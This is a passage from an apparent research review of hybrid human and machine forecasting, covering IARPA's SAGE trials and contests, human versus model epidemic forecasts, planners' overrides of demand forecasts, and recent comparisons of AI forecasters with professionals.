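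Other researchers have looked for ways to judge people before any questions resolve. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) uses other people's forecasts to estimate how accurate each person is likely to be. This avoids waiting several months for outcomes, but presumably works poorly when most of the crowd shares a mistake. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) trains a neural network to rank people by their expected accuracy on each question. It needs past results to learn from, so it can't be used before any questions have resolved.

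### What outsiders did with the same forecasts

IARPA's two public contests tested whether outsiders could find a better formula. In the 2018 contest, IARPA gave entrants human forecasts and a benchmark computed from them. The benchmark was much like the human part of SAGE's formula. It used recent forecasts, gave more weight to people who were accurate, updated often or had completed a short training course, and extremized the result.

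Entrants earned points for each day on which their Brier score was better than the benchmark's and lost points when it was worse. They could easily avoid losing points by copying the benchmark, which earned zero, but beating it was hard. To win one of the main prizes, a method had to beat the benchmark on more than half of the questions it attempted. A week before the contest ended, IARPA added smaller prizes for methods that beat it on only a third, and acknowledged that it had set "an extremely high bar".

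According to IARPA's page for the second contest, most entrants in the first used only the human forecasts and the benchmark. They gave more weight to accurate people and recent forecasts, then extremized, much as the benchmark did. Some used neural networks to set the weights. Only two added outside data or models, with mixed success. The best methods performed about as well as the benchmark, and none was significantly better. IARPA concluded that this approach had been "mined to exhaustion".

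The prize results are slightly more favorable. A team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory finished ahead of 16 others on 165 questions. It did not win the bonus for beating both the benchmark and the best of IARPA's funded research teams, but the runner-up, BEEFERS, won the equivalent bonus for lower places, according to IARPA's announced results. So at least one outside method apparently beat the funded teams, though only by a small margin.

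A difference in scoring may explain why the bonus went to the runner-up. The main ranking added up points over all days, so questions that stayed open longer counted more, while the bonus weighted every question equally. Suppose a team beats the benchmark by 0.02 a day on a question open for 100 days and loses by 0.30 a day on one open for 5 days. It finishes half a point ahead in total, but its average score across the two questions is 0.14 worse than the benchmark's.

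Entrants did much better in the second contest, in 2019. IARPA didn't publish the winners' scores with the results, but the payouts show roughly how well they did. Besides a fixed prize, each winner received one share of a bonus pool if they beat the benchmark by at least 5%, two shares for 10%, three for 15% and four for 20%. The payments IARPA announced fit a pool of $120,000 divided into 13 shares.

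| Place | Fixed prize | Total paid | Bonus shares | Implied improvement on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,000 | $69,923 | 4 | 20% or more |
| 2 | $22,000 | $49,692 | 3 | 15–20% |
| 3 | $15,000 | $42,692 | 3 | 15–20% |
| 4 | $10,000 | $28,462 | 2 | 10–15% |
| 5 | $7,500 | $16,731 | 1 | 5–10% |

The winner's margin was at least twice SAGE's 10% advantage over its control group, but the two contests used different sets of questions and possibly different benchmarks. Luck also helped the winner, because each entrant could submit up to 40 methods. Luck is less likely to explain why five separate entrants all beat the benchmark by at least 5%.

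IARPA had considered it "extremely unlikely" that a skilled person or a small group could match the benchmark on so many questions by judgment alone. But the announcement of the winners doesn't describe their methods, so the payouts don't show whether the improvement came from machine models, outside data or better human forecasters.

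## Deciding which questions need human attention

SAGE's forecasters covered every question, but an organization that produces thousands of machine forecasts can't have people study them all. Ideally, it would send people the questions where they are most likely to improve the forecast. Both trials produced some evidence on whether anyone can identify those questions in advance.

### Accuracy by data source

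In the first trial, 49 questions had machine forecasts, and Beger and Ward grouped them by data source. The table lists the groups from the machine's largest lead over the volunteers to its largest deficit. Lower scores are better.

| Subject or source of the data | Questions | Machine | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict events, five options | 4 | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.554 |
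| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.355 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.517 | 0.321 |
| International Monetary Fund | 1 | 0.222 | 0.325 | 0.252 |
| Stocks | 4 | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| Gold | 3 | 0.184 | 0.171 | 0.274 |
| US energy agency (such as oil prices) | 5 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| OECD (such as interest rates) | 7 | 0.430 | 0.356 | 0.534 |
| OPEC oil production | 5 | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.222 |
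| Earthquakes | 2 | 0.285 | 0.199 | 0.207 |
| Conflict events, yes/no | 7 | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.533 |
| Other | 2 | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.574 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.386 | 0.121 | 0.220 |
| Financial series | 2 | 0.580 | 0.290 | 0.488 |

The machine's three largest leads were all on counts that someone has to compile from records of individual events. The conflict questions used ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. On the conflict questions with five options, the volunteers scored 0.790, which is remarkably bad. If the testers scored the options as ordered brackets, giving each one equal probability would have scored 0.60 at worst, so many volunteers must have been confident in the wrong bracket.

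On yes/no questions from the same database, the machine scored 0.611, worse than the 0.50 for an even guess, and the volunteers beat it easily. So a question's subject was a poor guide to whether to trust the machine or the volunteers. Beger and Ward suspect that the problem was in the step that converted the model's projection into answer probabilities. If they are right, the volunteers led on these questions because of a fault that an engineer could fix.

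They suggest four explanations for the differences between sources. People without technical skills may have been unable to turn event records into a monthly count, which the software did automatically. When data came out monthly, people had fresher information because they could follow the news every day, while a model might produce only one or two different forecasts before the question closed. The other two explanations are faults in the data feeds. Some feeds were out of date, so the model had to forecast further ahead than necessary, and at least one, for Iraq's oil production, used a substitute source.

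A modern language-model forecaster that can search the news and run code should be much better at using fresh information, and people with similar tools can build counts from event records. The table is therefore a poor guide to whether people or machines would lead on these subjects today.

The results show how much a good division of labor could improve forecasts. With the 49 questions weighted equally, the volunteers averaged 0.33 and the machine 0.36, where lower is better. Giving the machine the eight questions about event counts and the volunteers the other 41 would have scored 0.27. But this division is based on the results themselves, so it overstates what anyone could have achieved at the time.

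The question counts are also tiny. Suppose the machine's and the people's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, and a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The gap between their average scores over two questions would then have a standard error of about 0.25, nearly as large as the machine's lead on Boko Haram or hacking. Only the gap on the five-option conflict questions is more than twice its standard error, and one such gap among 14 sources could easily be due to chance.

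### Predicting which source will do better

In the second trial, which had more data, the best time-series model scored nearly as well as the best human-only aggregate on the 153 questions that every model covered, despite a few very bad misses. The correlation between their scores was only 0.3.

A correlation of scores can't show how much averaging would help (see the previous section), but it is relevant to dividing up questions, where only the scores matter. If two sources have the same average score and their scores follow a bell curve, always picking the better one improves the average by

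σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and ρ is their correlation. With σ at 0.26, as the official results imply, and ρ at 0.3, the improvement is about 0.12. That is a large gain compared with SAGE's overall score of 0.3065.

Nobody could achieve all of it, because which forecast scores better depends partly on luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one source forecasts 60% and the other 80%. Both forecasts are equally far from the true probability, so they have the same expected score, but the 80% forecast will score better 70% of the time. A manager would have to know the outcome in advance to pick the better-scoring forecast every time.

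Benjamin and colleagues tested many features of the questions and data, alone and in combination, but found no clear relationship between them and whether the model or the people did better. SAGE was most accurate on yes/no questions and least accurate on questions with several unordered options, while topic, region and duration made no consistent difference. These differences don't help much in deciding which questions need human attention, since a question that is hard for everyone isn't necessarily one where a person can improve on the machine.

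Late in the season, enough questions had resolved to train a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. It predicted which machine forecasts would be clearly worse than an even guess and which would beat the human aggregate. On questions left out of training, its AUC was 0.69 for the first task and 0.60 for the second.

### What a weak filter is worth

For the first task, the AUC is the chance that the filter ranks a randomly chosen bad forecast as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter gives 1. The table shows what the AUC would mean for a reviewer with 100 forecasts, 20 of them bad, if the filter's suspicion scores for bad and acceptable forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width.

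| Forecasts checked | Bad ones found at random | With an AUC of 0.60 | With an AUC of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

With an AUC of 0.69, a reviewer who can check 20 forecasts finds about twice as many bad ones as by picking at random. That is a useful gain, but it leaves 12 of the 20 bad forecasts unchecked. To find 18 of the bad forecasts, the reviewer would have to check about 76 forecasts.

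The 0.60 is more discouraging because it applies to deciding when to prefer people to the machine. If people and the machine are each better on half the questions, a filter this weak would send about 57 questions in 100 to the better source, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

Finding the worst forecasts is a more promising use of a reviewer's time, because a few very bad scores can make a good average much worse. Suppose 95 machine forecasts have an average score of 0.25 and five have an average of 1.60, for an overall score of 0.32. A reviewer who finds those five and changes each to 50% improves the overall score to 0.26 without knowing the right answers.

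If the filter had an AUC of 0.69 and flagged ten of those 100 forecasts, about one would be terrible and nine would be fine. Automatically replacing all ten with 50% would take 1.1 points off the total for the terrible forecast but add about 2.3 for the others, making the average slightly worse. A weak filter is therefore useful for deciding which forecasts a person checks, but it shouldn't change forecasts automatically.

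Benjamin and colleagues thought that if the trial had continued, their filter might have been good enough to catch forecasts that were likely to be bad, but they never used it live. An organization would also have to wait until many of its own questions had resolved before it could train a filter.

### Warning signs in language models

A language model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which of its forecasts a person should check. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four language models on 4,974 yes/no questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and tried to predict when a language model would beat that forecast. The models' stated confidence was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.463 to 0.501. Their past record against the existing forecasts was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.681.

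These models had no access to search and were far weaker than the best current ones, so a stronger model's confidence might be more informative. Still, the result supports keeping a record of how the machine and people compare on each type of question, and testing a model's stated confidence before relying on it.

Another tempting rule is to review the questions on which a person and the machine disagree most. Tiwari and colleagues show mathematically why the size of a disagreement isn't enough. Let *d* be the second forecast minus the first, and let *e* be the first forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best fixed adjustment moves the first forecast toward the second by the fraction

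λ = −mean(*de*) / mean(*d*²)

Suppose the machine forecasts 60% on a group of questions and a reviewer forecasts 80%. If the events happen 70% of the time, λ is 0.5, and moving halfway toward the reviewer improves the forecast. If they happen 60% of the time, λ is 0, and the reviewer adds nothing, even though the disagreement is just as large. The reviewer's value depends on whether their disagreements have tended to point toward the truth, which an organization can calculate from past questions.

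Unlike the SAGE team, Tiwari and colleagues found a useful trait that is visible in advance, the number of people who had taken part. Their combined forecast gave the language models a net weight of about 20% in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, and 3% in the quarter with the most. Adding the models clearly improved forecasts from the crowd platform INFER, but had little or no effect on those from Polymarket, a large prediction market. The study can't show that participation caused the difference, but it suggests that a small team has more to gain from a machine forecast than a busy market does.

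A model's errors in recalling similar past questions may be another warning sign. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four commercial models to recall how past prediction-market questions had turned out. They then matched each new question to the ten most similar past ones. Models forecast worse on new questions where they had recalled more of the ten outcomes incorrectly. Failing to recall an outcome was also associated with worse forecasts, but only about a third as strongly.

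An organization could run this check before a question resolves, because the check needs only past questions with known answers. However, the analysis compared different models on the same question, so it is better evidence about which model to trust than about which questions to review. For open questions, Bhaskara and colleagues had to measure error as distance from the market price, which could be wrong.

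Even a correct list of the machine's weak areas can go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. The AI team was slightly behind on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but ahead on numerical ones, by 3.47 points per question. A year earlier, it had trailed on numerical questions by 23.2 points. Only 21 of the 2026 questions were numerical, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the differences between types. But an organization that assigned all numerical questions to people in 2025 would have had good reason to reconsider within a year.

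### Covering more questions with fewer people

IARPA also wanted hybrids to make human forecasters go further. The SAGE team tested one method live and two in simulations.

The live test used a recommender that ordered the open questions for each person. It based the order on the person's accuracy on similarly worded questions and on which questions the person and other forecasters had chosen to answer. The comparison group saw questions in a standard order based on popularity and closing date. After about two months, people with the personal ranking began to score consistently better, and their lead settled at around 7%. The difference was statistically significant.

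Some of this gain might have come from easier questions, because a system that steers people toward the kinds of questions they have done well on will also steer them toward easy ones. That raises their scores even if their forecasts are no better. Benjamin and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted this result for difficulty. The recommender also chose among people, not between people and the machine, so the 7% gain isn't evidence that anyone could predict where human judgment was needed.

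In the first simulation, the team randomly removed forecasters from the data to imitate a crowd spread over more questions. Machine forecasts prevented much of the resulting loss of accuracy in the aggregate forecast. This is encouraging for organizations with few forecasters, but removing people from old data can't show how the remaining forecasters would handle a heavier workload.

The second simulation dropped some of the worst-performing forecasters each time a group of questions resolved. A stricter version also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions once people had reached a consensus. The team scored a simple average of the remaining human forecasts, without any machine forecasts.

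| Forecasts kept | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| Random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Worst performers dropped | 61% | 0.376 |
| Worst performers dropped and popular questions capped | 38% | 0.375 |

Dropping weak forecasters produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. The cap then saved much work without reducing accuracy, which suggests that many forecasts on popular questions were redundant. Even randomly deleting 38% of the forecasts worsened the score by only about 1%.

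The accuracy gain would probably be smaller in a real system. Dropping poor forecasters helps a lot when a simple average counts them as much as good ones, but SAGE's actual formula already gave them less weight. The simulation also didn't test whether people would do good work after a manager moved them to neglected questions. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that how far such methods can stretch a fixed group of people remains an open question.

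Capping human attention to a question once people agree is also risky for oversight. People who have all seen the same machine forecast may agree because of it, and if the forecast is wrong, the cap would withdraw attention from a question that everyone has wrong. It would be safer to measure consensus among people who have not seen the machine's forecast.

### Faults in the data

Benjamin and colleagues drew two lessons from the machine's failures. The first was to put the quality of forecasts ahead of the number of questions covered. They had tried to provide a machine forecast for as many questions as possible, which meant using data that did not quite fit some questions. The resulting forecasts tended to be extreme. Some scored very well, but more scored very badly, which made the average score worse.

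The second lesson was to check the data before improving the model. The team at first focused on choosing good time-series models, which turned out to be the easier problem. Bad data caused most of the poor forecasts. The OECD and OPEC, for example, sometimes changed past figures when they published new ones, so a series that was correct one month could be wrong the next. Technical problems in the team's own software also corrupted many of the counts it built from ACLED's conflict records.

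The machine's largest lead in the first trial was on conflict counts, possibly because people found such series hard to build themselves. That difficulty also makes errors in the machine's series hard to notice, since a reviewer who can't rebuild the series has nothing to compare it with. An organization should therefore have someone with the right skills recalculate a few recent values from the original records, even where the machine has forecast better than people.

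Reviewers can sensibly start with forecasts near 0% or 100%, because bad data often led to extreme forecasts. These forecasts also score worst when they are wrong. A forecast of 98% for an event that doesn't happen scores 1.92, close to the worst possible score. If the display shows the data's source and date, a reviewer can check both without having an opinion about the event.

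## Averaging a human view or letting people override

No one could override the combined forecast in IARPA's trials, so evidence about overrides has to come from other fields. Researchers who forecast epidemics have scored human and model forecasts side by side and also pooled them. Companies that forecast demand for their products let staff change a statistical forecast, and the changed number becomes final.

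### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a machine gives an event a 20% chance, and a reviewer who has just read something new puts it at 90%. The reviewer could keep the machine's forecast, average it with their own to get 55%, or override it with 90%. The table gives the average Brier score over many such disagreements (lower is better). The reviewer is right if such events happen 90% of the time, and the machine is right if they happen 20% of the time.

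| Final forecast | Reviewer right | Machine right | Reviewer right half the time | Reviewer right three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 20% | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Average, 55% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Override, 90% | 0.18 | 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Compared with averaging, a correct override improves the score by 0.25 and a mistaken one worsens it by 0.73, about three times as much. The ratio is the same for any size of disagreement because the Brier score squares errors. Overriding therefore beats averaging only if the reviewer is right in more than three-quarters of disagreements. If the reviewer is right in less than a quarter of them, it is better to use the machine's forecast unchanged.

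The true probability often lies somewhere between the two forecasts. An override beats an average only if the truth is more than three-quarters of the way from the machine's forecast to the reviewer's. An organization can use the formula for λ in the previous section to estimate how far along the truth tends to be, based on past cases where the two disagreed.

The threshold also depends on how forecasts are scored. If the penalty is the size of the error, as with the percentage errors many companies use, a correct override gains as much as a mistaken one loses, so the reviewer only needs to be right more than half the time.

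### Where people beat epidemic models

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has coordinated influenza forecasting since 2013, and one early entry came entirely from people. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, called Epicast. Each week, volunteers looked at a chart of doctor visits for flu-like illness and drew the rest of the season's curve by hand. Epicast took the median of their curves as its prediction. It had 48 volunteers in 2014–15, with an average of 16 taking part each week, and 23 in 2015–16, with an average of 12.

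The forecasts covered six targets for the country and each of its ten health regions: the height and week of the season's peak, and the level of illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead. Across all six, Epicast came closer to the outcome than each of four statistical systems more than half the time. It did best on the short-term targets. The statistical systems almost always scored better on probabilities for the height and timing of the peak.

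The way Epicast measured confidence may partly explain that weakness. Each volunteer drew only one curve, so the software treated disagreement between curves as uncertainty. Farrow and colleagues point out that if every volunteer sees a 60% chance that next week's level will match this week's, they all draw the same flat line and the crowd looks almost certain.

In later studies, people forecast a full range of outcomes. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from 32 people between October 2020 and March 2021, with a median of six people per forecast. They compared the crowd's forecasts with the median forecast of the other models, five on average, that research groups had submitted to a shared forecast hub. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues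 (2024) repeated the exercise with 90 people over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021.

Both studies used the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. A range of 100 to 200 cases has a penalty of 100 if 150 cases occur and 300 if 210 occur. The full score is a weighted average of the penalties for several ranges and the error of the median forecast. In the table below, the models' combined forecast has a score of 1, so people did better where their score is below 1.

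| People's score, two weeks ahead | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, cases | 0.89 | – |
| Germany and Poland, deaths | 1.26 | – |
| UK, cases | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| UK, deaths | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The German and Polish results suggested using models to forecast deaths and people to forecast cases. Deaths follow cases after a delay that a model can calculate, but cases depend on events that are hard to model. In November 2020, Germany introduced a partial lockdown and stricter criteria for testing. Neither the people nor the models predicted the turn in cases, but the people adjusted their forecasts fastest.

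The UK results don't fit this pattern, and they depend on the scale. If 40,000 cases occur, the logarithmic scale treats forecasts of 20,000 and 80,000 as equally wrong because both are off by a factor of two. On the ordinary scale, the second error is twice as large. The models tended to forecast fewer cases than people did, so the ordinary scale favored the models when cases fell suddenly after the July peak. With only 13 weekly forecasts, a few weeks around that peak largely determined the score on the ordinary scale. I would treat the idea that people forecast cases better and models forecast deaths better as a hypothesis with limited support.

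Overconfidence is a clearer problem when people can replace a model's range. In Germany and Poland, people's 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The models were also overconfident about cases, but their ranges were wider. An organization could let a reviewer move the center of a forecast range while software sets the width from past errors.

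Keeping people involved was also difficult. In both studies, the median participant submitted forecasts only once. In Germany and Poland, only two people forecast every week, and both were among the researchers.

### Pooling people with the models

The German and Polish study also allows a rough comparison of averaging with overriding, because the crowd's forecast was included in the hub's official forecast. The official forecast was the median of all submissions, including a second model from the same team.

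| Score two weeks ahead (other models combined = 1) | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People's forecast used instead of the models | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| People's forecast and one extra model added | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Adding the human forecast gave nearly all of the benefit on cases and avoided nearly all of the harm on deaths. The comparison is imperfect because it involves an extra model, but that model was much worse than the hub's models on both targets and is unlikely to explain the gain on cases alone. The human forecast also came from a small crowd, and a single overseer's forecast would probably have been less reliable.

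A less accurate input can also be worth adding. Another of the team's models predicted deaths 22% worse than the hub's combined forecast, but adding it would have improved that forecast. This can happen when a model's errors differ from those of the others (see the earlier section on weighting).

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined predictions from people and models for the United States into what they called a "chimeric" forecast. Between January and June 2021, they collected predictions from 68 people on Metaculus, 323 people on Good Judgment Open, and 46 models. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models on average, but the people's combined forecast did about as well as the models' combined forecast. Adding people's predictions to the models' improved forecasts of cases but made no clear difference to forecasts of deaths.

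This evidence is limited because the study covered only six forecasts of each target, all made while the epidemic was mostly shrinking. The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts, which were far more common for people than for models. Weights based on past accuracy did not consistently beat equal weights.

Combining models alone raises a similar problem with weights. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) found that weights fitted to past performance worked well for COVID-19 deaths, where each model's skill was fairly stable, but less well for cases, where skill changed from week to week. For the 2024–25 flu season, the CDC combined forecasts from about 30 teams without fitting weights to their records. An organization with a short record of its reviewers' accuracy has good reason to start with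 equal weights.

But equal weighting doesn't always help. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between November 2019 and March 2020, the specialists estimated the probability that the next month's cases in each health zone would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20. The researchers compared these forecasts with two models of how the disease spreads between zones, and with a combined forecast that weighted the experts and the models equally.

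Overall, the experts and the models were about equally accurate. The experts tended to overestimate the chance of small flare-ups and underestimate the chance of large ones. For example, they gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December, and it had none. Adding the models improved the experts' forecasts at the two-case threshold. But the experts largely predicted that the outbreak would produce no cases in March, while the models did badly that month.

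Adding the models also made forecasts worse for zones outside the main survey. That result is less informative, because the researchers assigned a 0% forecast to every zone an expert didn't mention, and almost none of those zones had cases. The experts were at a disadvantage in the main comparison, since some answered up to two weeks before the models received their last data.

### Giving human judgment to the model

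People can also supply an input to the model and let it calculate the forecast. McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chimeric Forecasting* during the 2023–24 US flu season. They collected 696 forecasts from 25 people on Metaculus about when hospital admissions would peak in ten states and how high the peaks would be. One version of an epidemic model used only hospital data, and another also used the human forecasts.

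The version with human forecasts predicted more accurately beyond four weeks. Hospital data alone don't show how many people can still catch the flu, so the plain model tended to assume a very large number and project explosive growth. The human forecasts limited the predicted peak, but near the peak this made forecasts for the next one to four weeks worse, because admissions in some states really were growing explosively.

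This is almost the opposite of the Epicast result, where people did best in the short term and worst on the season's peak. The models probably explain the difference. Most of Epicast's competitors used the shape of past flu seasons, so they already contained information about how high a season usually gets. People improved forecasts most when the model they worked with lacked that information.

The flu study also shows how quickly a human forecast can become outdated. Four weeks after the peak, people's forecasts of its height were much worse than the plain model's. The combined model, which kept receiving hospital data, was still about as accurate as the plain one. An override left in place for a month could become outdated in the same way, so it should have an expiry date.

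In the UK study, people could adjust a model's estimate of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Software then calculated the resulting cases and deaths. The two-week-ahead forecasts of deaths made this way scored about twice as badly as the hub's, and most participants did better when they forecast deaths directly. For cases, the two methods gave similar results for most participants.

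The interface is a likely explanation for the poor scores. Participants could preview the cases their change implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't alter the assumed share of cases that ended in death. That share was probably changing quickly, because vaccination protected people from severe illness and infections shifted to younger people. Bosse and colleagues don't compare these forecasts with the unadjusted model's, so the scores may reflect the model's assumptions as much as people's changes. Even so, a reviewer who can change a model's input should see every output that depends on it.

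### Planners whose number is final

Business forecasting provides the most direct evidence on overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts of product demand from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software used a simple statistical method to forecast demand from past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to review the software's forecasts and settle the final ones. They changed 61–92% of the forecasts at the manufacturers and 8–14% at the retailer.

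In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' changes reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or slightly reduced it. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the manufacturers had made only the downward changes, the error would have fallen by over 20 points.

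In one of their examples, the software forecasts sales of 600 units, the planners raise this to 650, and the company sells 580. The override increases the error from 20 units to 70. Averaging the two forecasts would have given 625, an error of 45. When planners change a forecast in the wrong direction, averaging can limit the added error, but the result is still less accurate than the software's forecast.

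The measure of error may account for part of the gap between upward and downward changes. A forecast of 200 units is off by 100% if the company sells 100, but a forecast of 100 is off by only 50% if it sells 200. Percentage errors therefore penalize high forecasts more than low ones. The measure can't explain why so many upward changes went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute those mainly to optimism about promotions and price cuts.

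The retailer's results looked much worse, with upward changes raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher than likely sales. The same confusion could easily occur with probabilities. A security analyst who raises a forecast of an attack from 5% to 20% may believe an attack is more likely, or may only want people to prepare for one. An organization should ask for the probability first and decide separately how cautious to be.

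Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because planners make them only when they have reliable information, since a manager will notice a large change that goes wrong. Planners sometimes seemed to make small changes just to show that they were doing their job.

The later paper *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) supports the pattern but casts doubt on this explanation. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Again, upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward changes were the most useful. But there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues.

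The same analysis found that a statistical correction for bias improved the planners' adjusted forecasts. This is a good reason to treat an override as evidence about the right forecast, even when the person who made it has authority over the final number. If a reviewer's changes have usually been twice as large as they should have been, software can halve the next one, or at least show the reviewer that record.

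### When an override is justified

The best reason to override a machine is specific information it doesn't have. The laboratory experiments that Fildes and colleagues reviewed in 2006 support this fairly well. People often changed statistical forecasts when they had no extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation, and this reduced accuracy. In one experiment, they continued even though a display showed that their changes were costing them money. But when they had reliable information about an upcoming event that wasn't in the model, such as a sales promotion, their changes were likely to help.

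Disease forecasting also provides some support. People's quick response to Germany's lockdown fits this account, though nobody tested whether the news caused it. *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts* reports that a model forecast US COVID-19 cases one to three weeks ahead more accurately when it was given a crowd's answers about how well the public was complying with COVID-19 measures. The crowd supplied information the model lacked, and the model used it to produce the forecasts.

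But people can't always tell whether they know something the model doesn't. In November 2024, 114 public health officials had five minutes per question to forecast Pennsylvania's flu season (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*). Some based their forecasts of peak hospitalizations on vaccination rates or how well the vaccine matched the virus. Others just cited the peaks of recent seasons, which the model also had.

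The researchers considered a peak below 200 hospitalizations implausible. The officials gave it a 3% chance, while a simple model gave it 21%. The actual peak was 4,318, more than three times the highest of the previous three seasons, and the model did slightly better on that outcome, giving it a 7% chance compared with the officials' 5%. On the other question, about which type of flu would dominate, the officials gave the correct range a 25% chance and the model gave it 6%. Two questions in one state can't show which source is better in general, but they do show that it is easier to rule out an implausible outcome than to predict the actual one.

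Rapid change alone doesn't justify an override either. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that even combined model forecasts had trouble during periods of rapid change. But people also missed the turning points in Germany and the UK, so a model being unreliable doesn't mean that a person can do better.

The field evidence is therefore weaker than the laboratory evidence, and none of these studies randomly assigned the same disagreements to averaging or overriding. Averaging seems the safer default. To move the forecast further than averaging would, a reviewer should be able to name a fact, explain why the machine's forecast doesn't reflect it, and say in which direction and roughly how much it should change the forecast. Recording these reasons as part of the oversight process would also help show whether the reviewer judges such facts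 well.

Averaging is clearly wrong when a fact almost settles the question. Suppose a machine gives a 70% chance that a parliament will vote on a bill by Friday, but the reviewer has confirmed that the speaker moved the vote to the following week, so the reviewer forecasts 2%. If no vote takes place by Friday, the average of 36% would get a Brier score of 0.26, while overriding the machine would get a score of almost zero. The machine's forecast should no longer get half the weight, because it is based on the old schedule.

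## What people add when AI forecasts as well as they do

The machines in IARPA's trials were about as accurate as the paid workers who used them. Today's AI forecasters read the news, run their own calculations and roughly match teams of professionals. An organization that has an AI forecaster needs to know whether a person can still improve its forecasts. There is now good evidence about the AI's accuracy, but surprisingly little on this question.

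### How close AI is to the best people

The clearest comparison comes from Metaculus, whose FutureEval series has matched AI systems ("bots") against paid professionals since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which ten professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

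The two teams' forecasts receive a head-to-head score:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the bots would give an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

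| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams were equal. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots' true score could plausibly lie anywhere from about −6.5 to 6, or from 66% to 74% in the table's terms.

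The result also applies to teams rather than individual forecasters. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, compared with about −2 for most teams of two to ten bots. Adding more bots eventually lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An organization that buys one AI forecaster should therefore not assume that forecaster will be as accurate as the ten-bot team.

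ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters who last answered questions in 2024, using a statistical adjustment to account for the time gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast by July 2026. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41. That system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems had already caught up in May on the benchmark's other questions, which software generates from data series such as stock prices.

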